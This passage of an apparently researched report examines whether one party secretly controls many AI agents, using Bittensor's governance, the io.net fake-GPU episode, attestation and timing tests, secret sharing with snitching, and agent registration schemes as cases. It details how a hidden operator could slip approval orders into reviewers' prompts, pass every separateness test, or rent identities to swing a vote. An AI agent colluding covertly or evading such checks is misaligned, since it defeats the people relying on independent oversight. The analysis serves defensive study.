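The Gini coefficient can even fall, indicating more equal ownership, when an investigator discovers that several accounts have the same owner. Suppose one account holds ten tokens and ten others hold one each, giving a coefficient of about 0.41. If the ten small accounts turn out to have one owner, the network has two owners with ten tokens each instead of eleven owners, and the coefficient drops to 0.

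Merging accounts can never raise the Nakamoto coefficient, so a figure based on account names is a ceiling. A published coefficient of 7 means that seven or fewer parties could together pass the threshold, and the true number may be one. Voting-bloc entropy is a broader measure that can pick up colluders and like-minded strangers as well as a single owner, so a low value doesn't prove common control. It also depends on someone correctly judging which voters belong together, and nine agents with the same owner may look unconnected if they have never voted on anything that matters to that owner.

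### A network that sells itself as decentralised

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people in its own currency, TAO, for AI work. It consists of many *subnets*, each a small market for one kind of work. In each subnet, *miners* do the work and *validators* score it. The validators' scores are then combined, and scores from validators with more TAO behind them count for more.

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) measured who held the stake in all 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. The average Gini coefficient was 0.98. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held about 90% of the stake. In more than half the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts (three or fewer in a subnet of 400) together held a majority.

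Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, and their data stop just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets. The Gini coefficient is extreme partly because thousands of accounts need very little stake to take part. The number of accounts needed for a majority is stronger evidence of concentration, although a validator's stake can include TAO that other people have placed with it and could withdraw.

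As a remedy, Lui and Sun suggest capping the stake counted for any one account at the 88th percentile of accounts. This would help against holders who use only one account, but without a Sybil cost, a large holder could get around the cap by splitting the stake among several accounts.

These figures all concern holdings, but Bittensor's own documents also describe several powers that don't depend on them. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, which created the network, authorise every upgrade and change to the protocol. Bittensor's roadmap of February 2026 describes the three keyholders, known as the "Triumvirate", as trusted developers whom the foundation appointed, and explains that any two of them can approve a change. At that time the foundation also controlled the computers that add new entries to the blockchain.

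So for changes to the software, the Nakamoto coefficient is 2, however widely people hold TAO. If somebody can tell two of the key holders what to do, it is 1. Token holders cannot vote on these changes, because the developers removed an earlier voting system.

The foundation has announced a replacement. Under Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, last updated in August 2026, a selected group would propose changes, two of the three key holders would have to approve them, and up to 32 large validators and subnet owners would then have a day or two to object. A change would go through unless at least 51% voted against it. The plan was not yet live on the main network as of that update, and it says the objection stage will add no check until members have filled its seats. Half of those seats would go to subnet owners, with a limit of one per account, but an owner with several successful subnets could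 collect several seats by registering each subnet under a different account.

### One dispute, two accounts

In April 2026 these keys became part of a public dispute when Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. The company ran some of the most prominent subnets and had trained a large language model on them. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the three-key arrangement "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare alleged that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, effectively controlled the Triumvirate and made changes whenever he chose. He also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant by suspending payments to its subnets, removing its power to moderate its own discussion channels, retiring its infrastructure and selling tokens at damaging moments. The price of TAO fell 15% within two hours.

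Steeves replied the next day, as The Block reported in *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He wrote that he could not suspend payments and had no privileges beyond those of any other TAO holder. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because the subnets weren't running, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted removing Dare's ability to delete posts, but said Dare had been using it to remove honest criticism and that he later restored it. He said he didn't know what the complaint about infrastructure referred to. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate.

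The two men may both be right about the payments. Since December 2025, a subnet's share of newly created TAO has depended on how much TAO flows into or out of it, according to Bittensor's roadmap. Anyone who sells a subnet's tokens therefore slightly reduces the subnet's income, without using a key or breaking a rule. A founder who invested early can reduce it more than most. The validator operators described the same kind of influence in foundations that hand out voting weight.

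The documents only partly support Dare's more serious charge. They show that a small group appointed by one foundation can change the software, which meets this report's definition of common control if the foundation can direct the group. They don't show that Steeves personally directs the other key holders. A record of who signed each upgrade wouldn't settle that either, because three people would leave the same signatures whether they agreed with the upgrade or were following orders.

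### Emergency stops and official software

An earlier incident showed how quickly the foundation could halt the network. On 2 July 2024 a thief began emptying Bittensor accounts at 7:06 p.m. The foundation noticed unusual transfers twenty minutes later, and fifteen minutes after that it had put the network's validators behind a firewall in a "safe mode", according to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024). The foundation could use the same power for reasons other than stopping a theft.

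The foundation traced the $8 million in thefts to a malicious software package that someone had uploaded. The thief needed neither TAO nor any of the three keys. People run the software they get from a channel they trust, so whoever controls that channel has some power over everyone who installs from it.

Agent marketplaces have similar points of control. The holding account that received the 668 payments on Base is a *proxy*, a contract that passes each request to code stored elsewhere. Developers use proxies mainly so that they can replace that code later. If one party can replace this code, it could change the terms on which every agent in the marketplace gets paid.

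Some of these powers are publicly visible, unlike a secret agreement. A proxy's code and storage normally show which account may replace it, whether that takes one signature or several, and whether a change takes effect only after a fixed delay. A two-week delay gives the hospital group time to leave, although it doesn't stop the change. The code doesn't show the influence of hosting companies, software packages or people who can contact the key holders privately.

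Lawmakers and regulators have had to decide which of these powers count. Allen and colleagues recall that in 2013 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, separated ordinary users of virtual currency from "exchangers" and "administrators", and treated only exchangers and administrators as money transmitters. That distinction depends on what a party does rather than how much it holds. The version of the CLARITY Act that the US House of Representatives passed in July 2025 covered both. It did not consider a blockchain mature if one person, or a group under common control, could alter its rules alone or direct 20% or more of its votes. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation exempts services that run in a "fully decentralised manner" without an intermediary, but doesn't define the phrase. A regulator applying the 20% test to the twenty-member network above would see twenty holders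 with 5% each, and would still have to discover that nine of them were the same firm.

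## Can hardware or cryptography prove that agents are separate?

The simulation argument covers messages, but physical machines have limits that messages don't. One machine can't be in two cities at once, and a hard disk can't read from two places at once. Engineers have built tests based on limits like these, and others based on secure chips and cryptographic puzzles. The hospital group can learn a good deal about the reviewers' machines from these tests. But the group wants to know whether the reviewers have separate owners, and separate machines don't prove that, because one owner can buy several.

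### Signatures from two cities

Suppose reviewers four and seven are said to run in cities 1,000 km apart. The hospital group places a trusted computer near each of them. At the same instant, each computer sends its reviewer a different random number to sign with the reviewer's private key. Light takes 3.3 milliseconds (ms) to travel 1,000 km, or about 5 ms through optical fibre. If both signatures come back within 1 ms, neither reviewer can have learned the other's number before answering.

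One machine can't have produced both signatures either, because wherever it was, it would be at least 500 km from one of the group's computers. A round trip over that distance takes at least 3.3 ms.

The group has found two machines in two places, which can't have communicated about those numbers. Their other decisions could still have been arranged in advance. For example, one firm could install the same program in both cities, with the same instruction to approve the glove supplier.

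Only fast answers are informative, because a slow one may just mean that the network is busy. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2011), in *How to Tell if Your Cloud Files Are Vulnerable to Drive Crashes*, measured round trips from Boston over a week in 2010. They took between 86 and 463 ms to Santa Clara, California, and between 262 and 724 ms to Shanghai. Nobody could detect a difference of 3.3 ms among delays that vary this much, so the group needs a computer close to each reviewer.

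The test also doesn't suit language models, which need much longer than a millisecond to write a verdict. A reviewer that takes two seconds to answer could have consulted a machine anywhere on Earth. The group can set a 1 ms limit only for something trivial, such as a signature. That locates the machine with the signing key, but the model that writes the reviews may be somewhere else, and one model could write for all ten signing machines.

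Cryptographers also use machines that can't confer in *multi-prover proofs*, an idea from the late 1980s. A checker questions two "provers" separately and compares their answers. Suppose the provers claim that three colours are enough to colour a certain map without giving any two neighbouring regions the same colour. In each round, the checker asks each prover for the colour of one region. If it asks both about the same region, their answers must match, and if it asks about neighbouring regions, their answers must differ. If no such colouring exists, any script that the provers agreed on beforehand will fail for at least one pair of questions, so enough rounds will expose them.

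The proof is about the map, and it works just as well if one person owns both provers. Honest provers have to prepare together anyway, because they can't pass without using the same colouring.

### Copies on separate drives

A storage company can prove that it has a file by sending the file to the customer, but sending it three times doesn't prove that the company has three copies. Even three copies give little protection if they are all on one drive. Bowers and colleagues designed a test, the Remote Assessment of Fault Tolerance (RAFT), that lets a customer check remotely whether a file would survive a drive failure.

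RAFT relies on the time a hard disk needs to move its reading head. If one drive takes a second to fetch 100 random blocks (small pieces of the file), and the company returns them in half a second, the file must be on at least two drives. To show that the file would survive a failure, the customer also has to check that the drives hold enough spare data and share it evenly. The test works as follows:

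1. The customer or the company adds spare blocks to the file. To survive the loss of any t drives out of c, a file of m blocks must grow to at least mc/(c − t) blocks. With three drives and one permitted failure, 1,000 blocks become 1,500. Each drive holds 500, so any two drives have the 1,000 blocks needed to rebuild the file.
2. The two sides agree on which block goes on which drive.
3. The customer requests one random block from each drive. An honest company reads all three at once, but a company with only two drives has to read two blocks from one of them, which takes longer.
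4. The contents of those blocks determine which blocks come next, so the company can't read ahead or rearrange the requests to save time.
5. After many rounds, the company returns a *hash*, a short fingerprint of everything it has read. The customer checks the hash and the total time.

The test needs many rounds because internet delays vary much more than disk read times. Bowers and colleagues allow for a variation of 300 ms. A random read takes about 6 ms on the drives they tested, so a company with too few drives would fall 300 ms behind after roughly 50 rounds.

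A company might instead use enough drives but put too many blocks on some of them. In a simplified model with constant delays, Bowers and colleagues show that such a company passes each round with a probability of at most 1 − B, where

B = (α(c − t) − t) / ((1 + α)(c − t))

and α is the amount of spare data as a fraction of the original file. For the file of 1,500 blocks, α is 0.5 and B is 0, so the formula gives no protection. If the file grows to 2,000 blocks, α is 1 and B is 1/4. The company then has at most a 75% chance of passing one round, and about a 0.3% chance of passing 20.

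Bowers and colleagues used RAFT to test Mozy, a commercial backup service, and confirmed that the service could survive at least one drive failure. They designed the test for companies that cut corners to save money, and they acknowledge that it fails against a company that sets out to deceive. Such a company can encrypt every block and keep the encryption key on one extra drive. Its response times hardly change, but if the extra drive fails, the customer loses the whole file. According to Bowers and colleagues, no efficient test can detect this. The founder's key in the glove example creates the same problem, because the parts are spread out but one hidden item controls them all.

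RAFT's timings also don't apply to solid-state drives, which have no moving head. Bowers and colleagues argued that a company trying to save money wouldn't buy them, since they cost more than $2 per gigabyte in 2011, compared with about 7 cents for hard disks.

Storage networks such as Filecoin, a blockchain that pays people to store files, use a later method called *proof of replication*. The storage provider scrambles each copy of a file differently, using a deliberately slow process, and then has to answer frequent random questions about the copies. It can't scramble a copy again in time to answer, so prompt answers show that it is storing every copy. But as in the storage tests that Douceur analysed, one firm with enough space can pass as ten providers.

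### What a signed report covers

*Remote attestation* is a signed statement from a secure chip about which software it is running. Suppose the hospital group wants to check reviewer seven in this way:

1. The chip's manufacturer has built a secret signing key into the chip and issued a certificate for it.
2. When the machine loads the reviewer's program into protected memory, the chip computes a hash of the program. Changing even one character of the program would change the hash.
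3. The group sends a new random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old report.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the hash, the random number and, usually, a public key that the program has just created.
5. The group checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the hash with that of the program it expects. It then uses the public key to communicate with that particular copy of the program.

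If everything matches, a genuine chip is running the expected program, and the hosting company can't read or alter that program, though it can still switch the machine off.

The report doesn't show who pays for the machine, so one customer can rent ten machines and obtain ten valid reports. Ten reports may even come from fewer than ten machines, since one chip can protect several programs at once. To protect users' privacy, some systems also hide which chip signed a report.

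The report covers the reviewer's instructions only if they are included in the hash. If the program loads its system prompt later, the operator can add an order to approve the glove supplier without changing the hash. If the prompt is part of the program, and the program accepts no other instructions, the operator can't add that order unnoticed. The hospital group could then read the prompt and decide to trust the reviewer regardless of who owns it. The owner might still influence the verdict by choosing which documents the reviewer sees.

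A reviewer that sends its text to a vendor's model can prove which program sent the text, but it can't prove which model answered unless the vendor's machines produce their own reports.

Updates change the hash, so a group that approves each new hash will notice every update. Approving each one is a lot of work, and accepting any version the developer has signed is easier, but that lets the developer change all ten reviewers in one evening while every report remains valid.

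Attestation also assumes that people can't extract the signing key from a chip they own. Researchers have repeatedly extracted keys from chips that were supposed to protect them. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report that a secure chip is running a particular program.

People have faked machines to make money. io.net runs a network that rents out graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, on behalf of many owners. In April 2024, it was planning to give its own cryptocurrency tokens to people who had contributed GPUs. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* describes how users faked GPUs to collect these rewards. The company's chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, said that about 1.8 million virtual GPUs tried to connect, according to ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024).

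The company's first attempt to remove the fakes didn't work. The network had recently reported more than half a million nodes, and tests reduced this to 120,000 "verified" ones, according to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*. People had cheated on those tests too. Some had bought virtual GPUs from others, and some had used leaked user IDs to make fake nodes appear in the network's public list. Shadid's final count was about 12,000 real, active GPUs.

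ABMedia reports that some of the machines that disappeared belonged to honest owners, whom a security update disconnected because they hadn't restarted their software. The case doesn't show that one party was behind all the fakes, because the figures come from a company defending itself against critics and Shadid blamed "someone or some group".

Signed reports would have exposed GPUs that existed only in software, at least if the network had admitted only GPU models with a built-in signing key. They would not have shown whether the 12,000 real GPUs belonged to thousands of people or to a dozen.

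### Keys that one machine holds whole

An ordinary *proof of knowledge* lets reviewer four convince the hospital group that it knows its private key without revealing the key. But "reviewer four" may be several machines that each hold a piece of the key. They can produce the proof using *multiparty computation*, a method for calculating a joint result without sharing the inputs, even though none of them has the whole key. Or the key may be inside a secure chip that follows somebody else's rules. For example, a glove manufacturer could pay the reviewer's owner to use a chip that will not sign any rejection of the manufacturer's gloves.

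Dziembowski, Faust and Lizurej (2023) tried to rule out both arrangements. They call an algorithm *individual* if, however it is implemented, at least one user knows all the secrets it uses.

An ordinary computer can calculate hashes far faster than a group of machines can by multiparty computation. The checker therefore sets a task that combines the key with a very large number of hashes, and imposes a deadline. Suppose the task requires ten million hashes. If a single machine can finish them in one second, and machines working jointly manage 1,000 hashes per second, the group would need 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. An answer within a few seconds shows that one machine had the whole key.

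In 2024, a team led by Mahimna Kelkar proposed a similar idea called *complete knowledge*. *On the Pitfalls of Modeling Individual Knowledge* (Ciszewski, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that both ideas are meant to ensure that the prover stores the secret on a machine it controls. The paper also reports a flaw in some of the schemes and practical attacks that use it against two of them. One is the 2024 scheme, and the other is a set of puzzles from 2015 intended to stop cryptocurrency miners from handing their work to other people's machines.

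Those schemes treat hashing a long message as a single indivisible step, but real hash functions process the message piece by piece and keep a short running result. If each of the ten million messages starts with the key and ends with a different number, the owner of the key can process the first part once and send the running result to a second machine. The second machine can then finish all ten million hashes without seeing the key, so a fast answer no longer shows that the machine doing the work had the key.

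Ciszewski and colleagues propose modified versions of both schemes that don't rely on this assumption about long messages. They say the full version of their paper will include a formal security analysis of the modified schemes.

Even a sound proof has limited value to the hospital group. It would show that a reviewer's key isn't divided among several parties, and might show that no outsider's chip restricts its use. It wouldn't show that only one party has the key, because the owner could have given away copies. It also wouldn't show that the ten reviewers' keys are on ten different machines. A machine could use the method to prove that it holds all ten keys, which would be strong evidence of common control, but a hidden operator has no reason to volunteer that proof.

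### Deterring holders from pooling a secret

Sometimes the relying party depends on a secret staying divided, like the patient-records key that any three of five agents can rebuild. Even if the agents have separate owners, three of them can pool their shares without anyone else knowing.

Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Sharing with Snitching*, try to make it too risky for the holders of a secret's shares to rebuild the secret early. Each holder pays a deposit to a "judge", typically a smart contract. The "dealer", who has the secret, then gives out the shares and sets a date before which nobody may rebuild the secret. If holders rebuild it early, at least one of them can prove that another took part, and the judge can then confiscate that other holder's deposit.

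Having the dealer sign every share isn't enough to prove who leaked one. Holder two could show the judge a signed share that was issued to holder four, as evidence that holder four leaked it, but colluders can remove the signatures before exchanging shares. They can also use multiparty computation to learn what they want without seeing one another's shares. And a dishonest dealer, who knows every share, could use one to frame an innocent holder.

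The scheme instead relies on hashing being slower when done jointly than on one machine. Rebuilding the secret takes so many hashes that at least one colluder has to do much of the work on its own machine, and the inputs to those hashes are the evidence. An honest holder's share never enters such a calculation, so even the dealer and all the other holders together have only a negligible chance of framing that holder. The scheme also covers colluders who learn only part of the secret or cheat only occasionally. If they rebuild the secret with 10% probability, they produce usable evidence with close to 10% probability.

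This protection requires honest holders to calculate some hashes jointly, by multiparty computation, when they receive their shares. If all n holders are needed to rebuild the secret, the number of joint hashes is κ, a setting that determines the strength of the scheme. If fewer are enough, the number is n²κ. With κ = 128, the hospital group's five agents would have to calculate 3,200 hashes jointly. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement. Their version also works against colluders who get help from a trusted third party, such as a smart contract.

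The scheme relies on colluders not trusting one another. A party that owns three of the five agents can rebuild the key alone, and nobody can report it. Dziembowski and colleagues say that security is impossible in this case. They assume that any group of holders who share an owner, or who trust one another completely, is too small to rebuild the secret. So the hospital group would have to know already that no one owns three of the agents.

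An informer also needs evidence, so if all the colluders send their shares to one leader, only the leader can report the others. Dziembowski and colleagues suggest paying informers part of the confiscated deposits, but leave the details to later work. The evidence also stops proving collusion once the holders have legitimately rebuilt the secret. The scheme therefore suits sealed bids, votes and documents with a publication date much better than a patient-records key that doctors need every day.

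Colluders can also discourage informers by agreeing to penalize anyone who reports the group, which *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) calls "smart collusion". The paper proves that no scheme can be unconditionally secure against such colluders, even if informers are anonymous and can identify everyone involved. However, its own scheme, which requires a small deposit, can withstand colluders who put up deposits roughly t times as large, where t is the number of holders needed to rebuild the secret. If t is three and honest holders deposit $1,000, colluders would need to risk more than about $3,000 to keep one another quiet.

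*Traceable secret sharing* deals with colluders who put their shares into a program that rebuilds secrets for other people. An investigator who obtains the program can test it to find out whose shares it contains. This doesn't help against colluders who use multiparty computation instead of building such a program. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) also proves an impossibility result for programs that remember earlier tests.

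If one holder reports another, the hospital group has some evidence that they have different owners, since a single owner would lose its own money. But a rich owner might stage a report to make its agents look separate, at the cost of the deposit minus any reward for informing. If nobody reports anyone, the group learns very little, because honest holders, successful colluders and a single owner would all be silent.

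### One firm that passes every test

Suppose one firm owns all ten glove reviewers and runs each one on a rented machine in a different city. Each machine has its own secure chip, drive and signing key. All ten reviewers sign random numbers within a millisecond, store their own copies of a file, produce valid reports and prove that their keys are undivided. Ten separate firms with one machine each would get the same results.

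One owner with ten machines can pass any test that ten owners with one machine each can pass. The single owner pays about as much as the ten owners would pay in total, so the tests don't create a Sybil cost, meaning an extra cost for posing as several parties. They do prevent the owner from faking all ten machines on one cheap computer.

The table shows the most that the hospital group could learn about each layer of control.

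| Layer | What the tests can show at best | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Nothing | Whether one firm pays for and profits from all ten reviewers |
| Instructions | Each reviewer follows a prompt that the group has read | Who wrote the prompts and who chooses the documents |
| Model and updates | Each reviewer runs a known model on its own machine, and any update changes the hash | Who writes the updates, and who controls a model that runs elsewhere |
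| Machines | The reviewers run on ten machines in ten places, and the hosts can't alter them | Who rents the machines and can switch them off |
| Keys | The program itself has no hidden override, and each signing key is whole | Who has copies of the signing keys, and whether an override exists outside the program |

Most real agents would do worse than the middle column suggests, because they call a vendor's model, load their instructions after starting and accept updates automatically. A valid report therefore covers only a small part of what determines their behaviour. To find out who owns the agents, the hospital group would need information from someone who dealt with the buyer, such as the hosting company that took the payment.

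## Does registering agents to known people or firms settle it?

The hospital group could refuse any reviewer whose owner hasn't registered, and then count owners instead of agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early form of this idea, in which agents would carry identifiers that tell a service which agent it is dealing with. A registrar can ask for passports and company papers, which no test of messages or machines can provide. But registration records who signed up for an agent, and somebody else may be controlling it.

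### How registration ties an agent to its owner

Suppose reviewer four's owner goes to a *registrar*, an organisation that checks who people are.

1. The owner shows the registrar a passport or company papers.
2. The registrar signs a *credential*, a statement that the holder of a certain public key has passed the check.
3. The owner uses the matching private key to sign a second statement, which names the agent's own public key, what the agent may do and until when.
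4. When reviewer four offers a review, the hospital group sends it a new random number, and the agent signs the number.
5. The group checks all three signatures, and looks up whether the registrar or the owner has since *revoked* (cancelled) either statement.

The lookup is necessary because signatures don't expire on their own. If a thief copies the agent's key on Tuesday, the owner's statement will still look valid on Wednesday unless the group learns that the owner has revoked it. A registrar can publish a list of revoked credentials or issue credentials that expire within days. Reid and colleagues point out that systems without a central provider have no reliable way to tell everyone about a revocation. Those systems mostly rely on credentials that expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

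If all ten reviewers' signatures lead back to one owner, the group has found common control. If they lead to ten owners, one party could still have made all ten registrations, and how likely that is depends on how carefully the registrar checked identities. The group also has to count each credential only once. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of agent identity standards, warns that one agent can run as hundreds of copies at once, each presenting the same valid credential to inflate a vote.

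### Two recent designs

In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tie an agent to both its owner and its program. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (October 2026) proposes a framework called ABCD after its four layers: algorithm, behaviour, cryptographic identity and delegation.

| | Binding Agent ID | ABCD |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the owner | An approved institution, which can keep the owner's name off the public record | Possibly nobody, since owners can use an existing login or a key they made themselves |
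| What goes on the blockchain | The owner's list of agents, and hashes of each agent's program and settings | The agent's key, a hash of its model and a record of its owner |
| What the relying party verifies | Proofs that the owner's face matched, the settings are the registered ones and the program ran correctly, plus a signed permission | The agent's signature, its owner, the limits and dates of its authority, and whether its behaviour fits its record |
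| How the owner revokes | Marks the agent "deregistered", which removes it from the list but keeps its history | Cancels the permission, after which a blockchain wallet refuses the agent's transactions |
| What the authors tested | The fees and speed of a prototype | Nothing in practice; they offer three theorems and a worked example |

The public list in Binding Agent ID would help the hospital group, because two reviewers on the same list have the same owner. But none of the registration steps that Lin and colleagues describe checks whether a person has registered twice or whether two companies have the same owner.

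Their tests don't address this either. On a test network, registering an owner used 390,325 units of "gas", the measure of computing work that determines blockchain fees, and registering an agent used 507,763. On an ordinary computer with an Apple M1 chip, proving the face match, the settings and three turns of conversation took about 163 seconds in total. Checking the last proof took 93 milliseconds. A reviewer could wait 40 seconds for each turn's proof, but that might be too long for a trading agent.

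The face match proves only that two lists of 128 numbers are similar enough, and the owner's device supplies both lists. This may stop a thief who doesn't have the stored list, but an owner who lends out the agent can lend the list too. The example agent in the paper belongs to a laptop retailer's sales division, so the match could at most identify one of the division's employees.

ABCD is most detailed about revocation. In its example, Alice decides to revoke her trading agent's authority while a $50,000 trade is waiting. Trades above $10,000 wait 64 blocks (batches of blockchain entries), or about 13 minutes, and a revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. To stop the trade, Alice therefore has to notice the problem and send the revocation within 44 blocks, or just under nine minutes.

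The framework offers much less protection against false identities than the title of one theorem, "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance", suggests. The theorem proves only that an attacker without reviewer four's private key has a negligible chance of passing as reviewer four. According to a remark after the proof, it doesn't cover the mass creation of new, valid identities, which the framework relies on registration fees to limit. "Alice" may also be only a key, so one person could create ten keys and register ten agents under ten apparent owners.

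### Telling people apart without naming them

Many honest owners won't want to publish their names. *Personhood credentials* (2024) describes a credential that shows only that its holder is a real person who hasn't already received one from the same issuer. Holders have to renew it or verify themselves again periodically, and neither the issuer nor the websites can track them across sites.

The credential can still show that two accounts on one site belong to different people. In one common method, it contains a secret number s, and the holder's software calculates

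tag = H(s, name of the service),

where H is a hash function. The software sends the tag with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which in this case shows that the tag comes from a credential the issuer signed, without revealing s or which credential it is. A person always gets the same tag on the glove board and a different tag on any other site. Nobody without s can connect the two.

If reviewers four and seven present different tags from the same issuer, they are using two different credentials. If the issuer gives each person only one credential, these two belong to different people, and the hospital group learns this without learning either name.

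The guarantee weakens when the group accepts several issuers, because a person can get a credential from each. With five issuers, ten tags might belong to only two people. In general, if issuer i allows each person kᵢ identities, one person can have up to the sum of all the kᵢ (Porcelli, 2026, *Clear Human Web*).

European governments may become the largest issuers. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026, with identity data that is unique within that state. But Porcelli notes that the current wallet design lets a person hold several pseudonyms at one service, or delete one and get another, so allowing one account per pseudonym doesn't limit people to one account each. Porcelli's own design for today's wallets uses anonymous single-use tokens instead of tags. These would show that a person vouches for each reviewer, but not whether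 the same person vouches for two of them.

Proof of personhood limits how many people can register, but each of them can still run any number of agents. Porcelli deliberately allows a person's programs to use that person's tokens, and a site can't tell whether a program or the person is using them. One person could therefore use a single credential to run a thousand reviewers unless the glove board sets its own limit, such as one vote per tag.

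### What 100 rented registrations cost

An operator who can't invent people can pay real ones. Porcelli mentions Idena, a blockchain project that verified people by having them all take a test at the same time. "Puppeteers" ended up renting the keys. *Personhood credentials* predicts that "authentication farms" will appear wherever a credential can verify unlimited accounts. People would verify accounts and hand them to AI agents, much as people already solve "prove you are human" puzzles for bots for a fraction of a cent.

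Suppose an operator rents 100 registrations at an invented price of $20 each, for a total of $2,000. Registering 100 owners and 100 agents adds about $269, based on Lin and colleagues' gas figures, a gas price of one billionth of an ether (Ethereum's currency) and an ether price of $3,000. Honest owners also pay to register, but they don't pay rent. The rent is therefore a Sybil cost, which the tests of hardware and computing power couldn't create.

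Now suppose the operator is a glove supplier that stands to make $100,000 from a contract, and 180 honest reviewers vote 130 to 50 against it. With 100 rented votes, the supplier wins 150 to 130, having spent $2,269 to gain $100,000. The rent would have to be nearly $1,000 per registration to make the fraud unprofitable.

Registration works far better against large numbers of false identities than against small panels of them. In 2017, bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to a US government consultation on internet regulation, according to *Personhood credentials*.

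| Target | Registrations needed | Rent at $20 each |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of a five-member panel | 3 | $60 |
| The vote of 180 reviewers | 100 | $2,000 |
| As many comments as in 2017, with one per person | 18 million | $360 million |

The operator's larger problem may be that 100 people know they have rented out a credential. Suppose each has a 2% chance of reporting the fraud, independently of the others, and a single report loses the supplier the contract. The fraud succeeds with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, and the expected gain of $13,300 still exceeds the cost. If each person has a 4% chance of reporting, the probability falls to 1.7% and the expected gain to about $1,700, so the supplier loses money on average. A small rise in the chance of a report can therefore matter more than a large rise in rent. However, the people renting out credentials may never learn about the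 glove contract, and those who do would have to admit their own part in the fraud to report it.

### Registrations that are genuine but misleading

A *shell company* exists on paper but has little or no business of its own. If one firm sets up ten of them and each registers a reviewer, the register correctly shows ten companies. A registrar could ask who ultimately owns each company, but the answers come largely from the companies themselves, and the firm can pay other people to act as owners. Requiring each company to name a real person doesn't solve this, because the firm can name ten employees who all take instructions from the same manager.

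Thieves can also use other people's registrations. Regular renewal limits the damage. If a credential needs a passport check every month, a thief can use it for at most a month. Renewal doesn't stop renting, because the real holder can turn up for the check. Revocation may also be slow to take effect. In Porcelli's design, when a government cancels someone's identity document, that person can't collect new tokens, but any already collected work until the current period ends.

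Someone else can gain control of an agent after registration without any change in the register. An owner can sell the company or give somebody the keys. When a leaked key let strangers take over any agent on Moltbook, the list of owners stayed the same.

Both designs try to detect such takeovers. With Binding Agent ID, an intruder who replaces the agent's program or settings can't produce matching proofs. The proofs can also show that a reply came from a particular vendor's server, but they don't show which model wrote it or whether someone planted instructions in a document the agent read.

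ABCD instead compares an agent's behaviour with its past record. Alice's agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a tolerance of 45 milliseconds. She gets an alert when the response time reaches 280 milliseconds, but a rise of 30 milliseconds wouldn't trigger one. Response time wouldn't help the hospital group much, because an extra instruction to approve one glove supplier may not slow a reviewer down. A record of past verdicts might reveal the change, but only after several suspicious approvals.

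### The registrar as a central party

A registrar can do much of what the hospital group fears from a hidden operator. It can revoke the strict reviewers just before a vote, or register ten reviewers of its own. In 2024, Chan and colleagues raised the concern that measures like theirs could concentrate power. Douceur's proofs help explain why designers still turn to a trusted authority, since the alternatives work only under conditions that large networks rarely meet.

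One reply is to have several registrars. *Personhood credentials* favours this because people can then choose whom to trust, and no single issuer can dictate terms to everybody. But each person can then collect several credentials. The glove board could address this by requiring credentials from three of five registrars for each identity, and accepting each credential only once. Someone with all five credentials could then register only one identity. If one dishonest registrar issued credentials freely, a person would still need two from the other four for each identity, and so could have at most two. Everyone would have to enrol with three registrars, though, and some honest people would give up or fail to qualify.

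Public logs expose some kinds of cheating. If a registrar serves a city of 50,000 adults and its log contains 80,000 credentials, anyone can see that something is wrong. But 100 invented people among 40,000 real ones would not stand out, and 100 were enough to win the contract. Porcelli's design includes a public list of accepted issuers and their current keys. If an issuer signs tokens without checking anyone, every site that accepts its tokens will admit false identities until somebody removes its key from the list. Whoever maintains the list then has some of the power the registrar had.

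Registration schemes can also limit what registrars learn about the people they register. Porcelli uses *blind signatures*, which let an issuer sign a token without seeing it, so the issuer can't recognise the token later, even if the site that received it helps. A government that ran an issuer could find out who holds tokens and how often they collect more, but it couldn't use the tokens to find out which sites those people visit. This protects a reviewer's privacy, but the government could still refuse to issue tokens to that reviewer. Blind signatures also make liability harder to enforce, because the hospital group has no one to sue if nobody can connect a fraudulent review to a name.

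### What the Australian framework suggests

The Australian government's industry department commissioned Reid and colleagues' framework and published it on 10 August 2026. It suggests three measures against false identities:

- Each human being gets at most one root credential, from which any others derive.
- Every agent has a link to a human owner, which lets others see when several agents share one.
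- Investigators search account data and behaviour for clusters of identities that one party may be running.

Reid and colleagues suggest these controls but make no policy recommendations. They expect that a reputation service could use ownership links to ignore endorsements between agents with the same owner.

The evidence they cite shows that false identities are a problem, not that these measures work. They cite Douceur on how the attack works, Cui and Du's debate experiments, and the high number of agents per owner on Moltbook, which unconfirmed registrations may have inflated. The agent that spread false answers in Cui and Du's experiments could have had a valid credential and an honest owner. Of the three measures, only the search for suspicious behaviour could have caught it, and such searches produce false alarms.

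Reid and colleagues also say that most relying parties cannot use these measures yet because no widely trusted organisation issues agent credentials, although the technical standards for them are mature. They compare this with Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates websites need for secure connections, which almost the whole web came to use. They think a government-funded standards body might be best placed to organise something similar for agents, but none has taken on the job.

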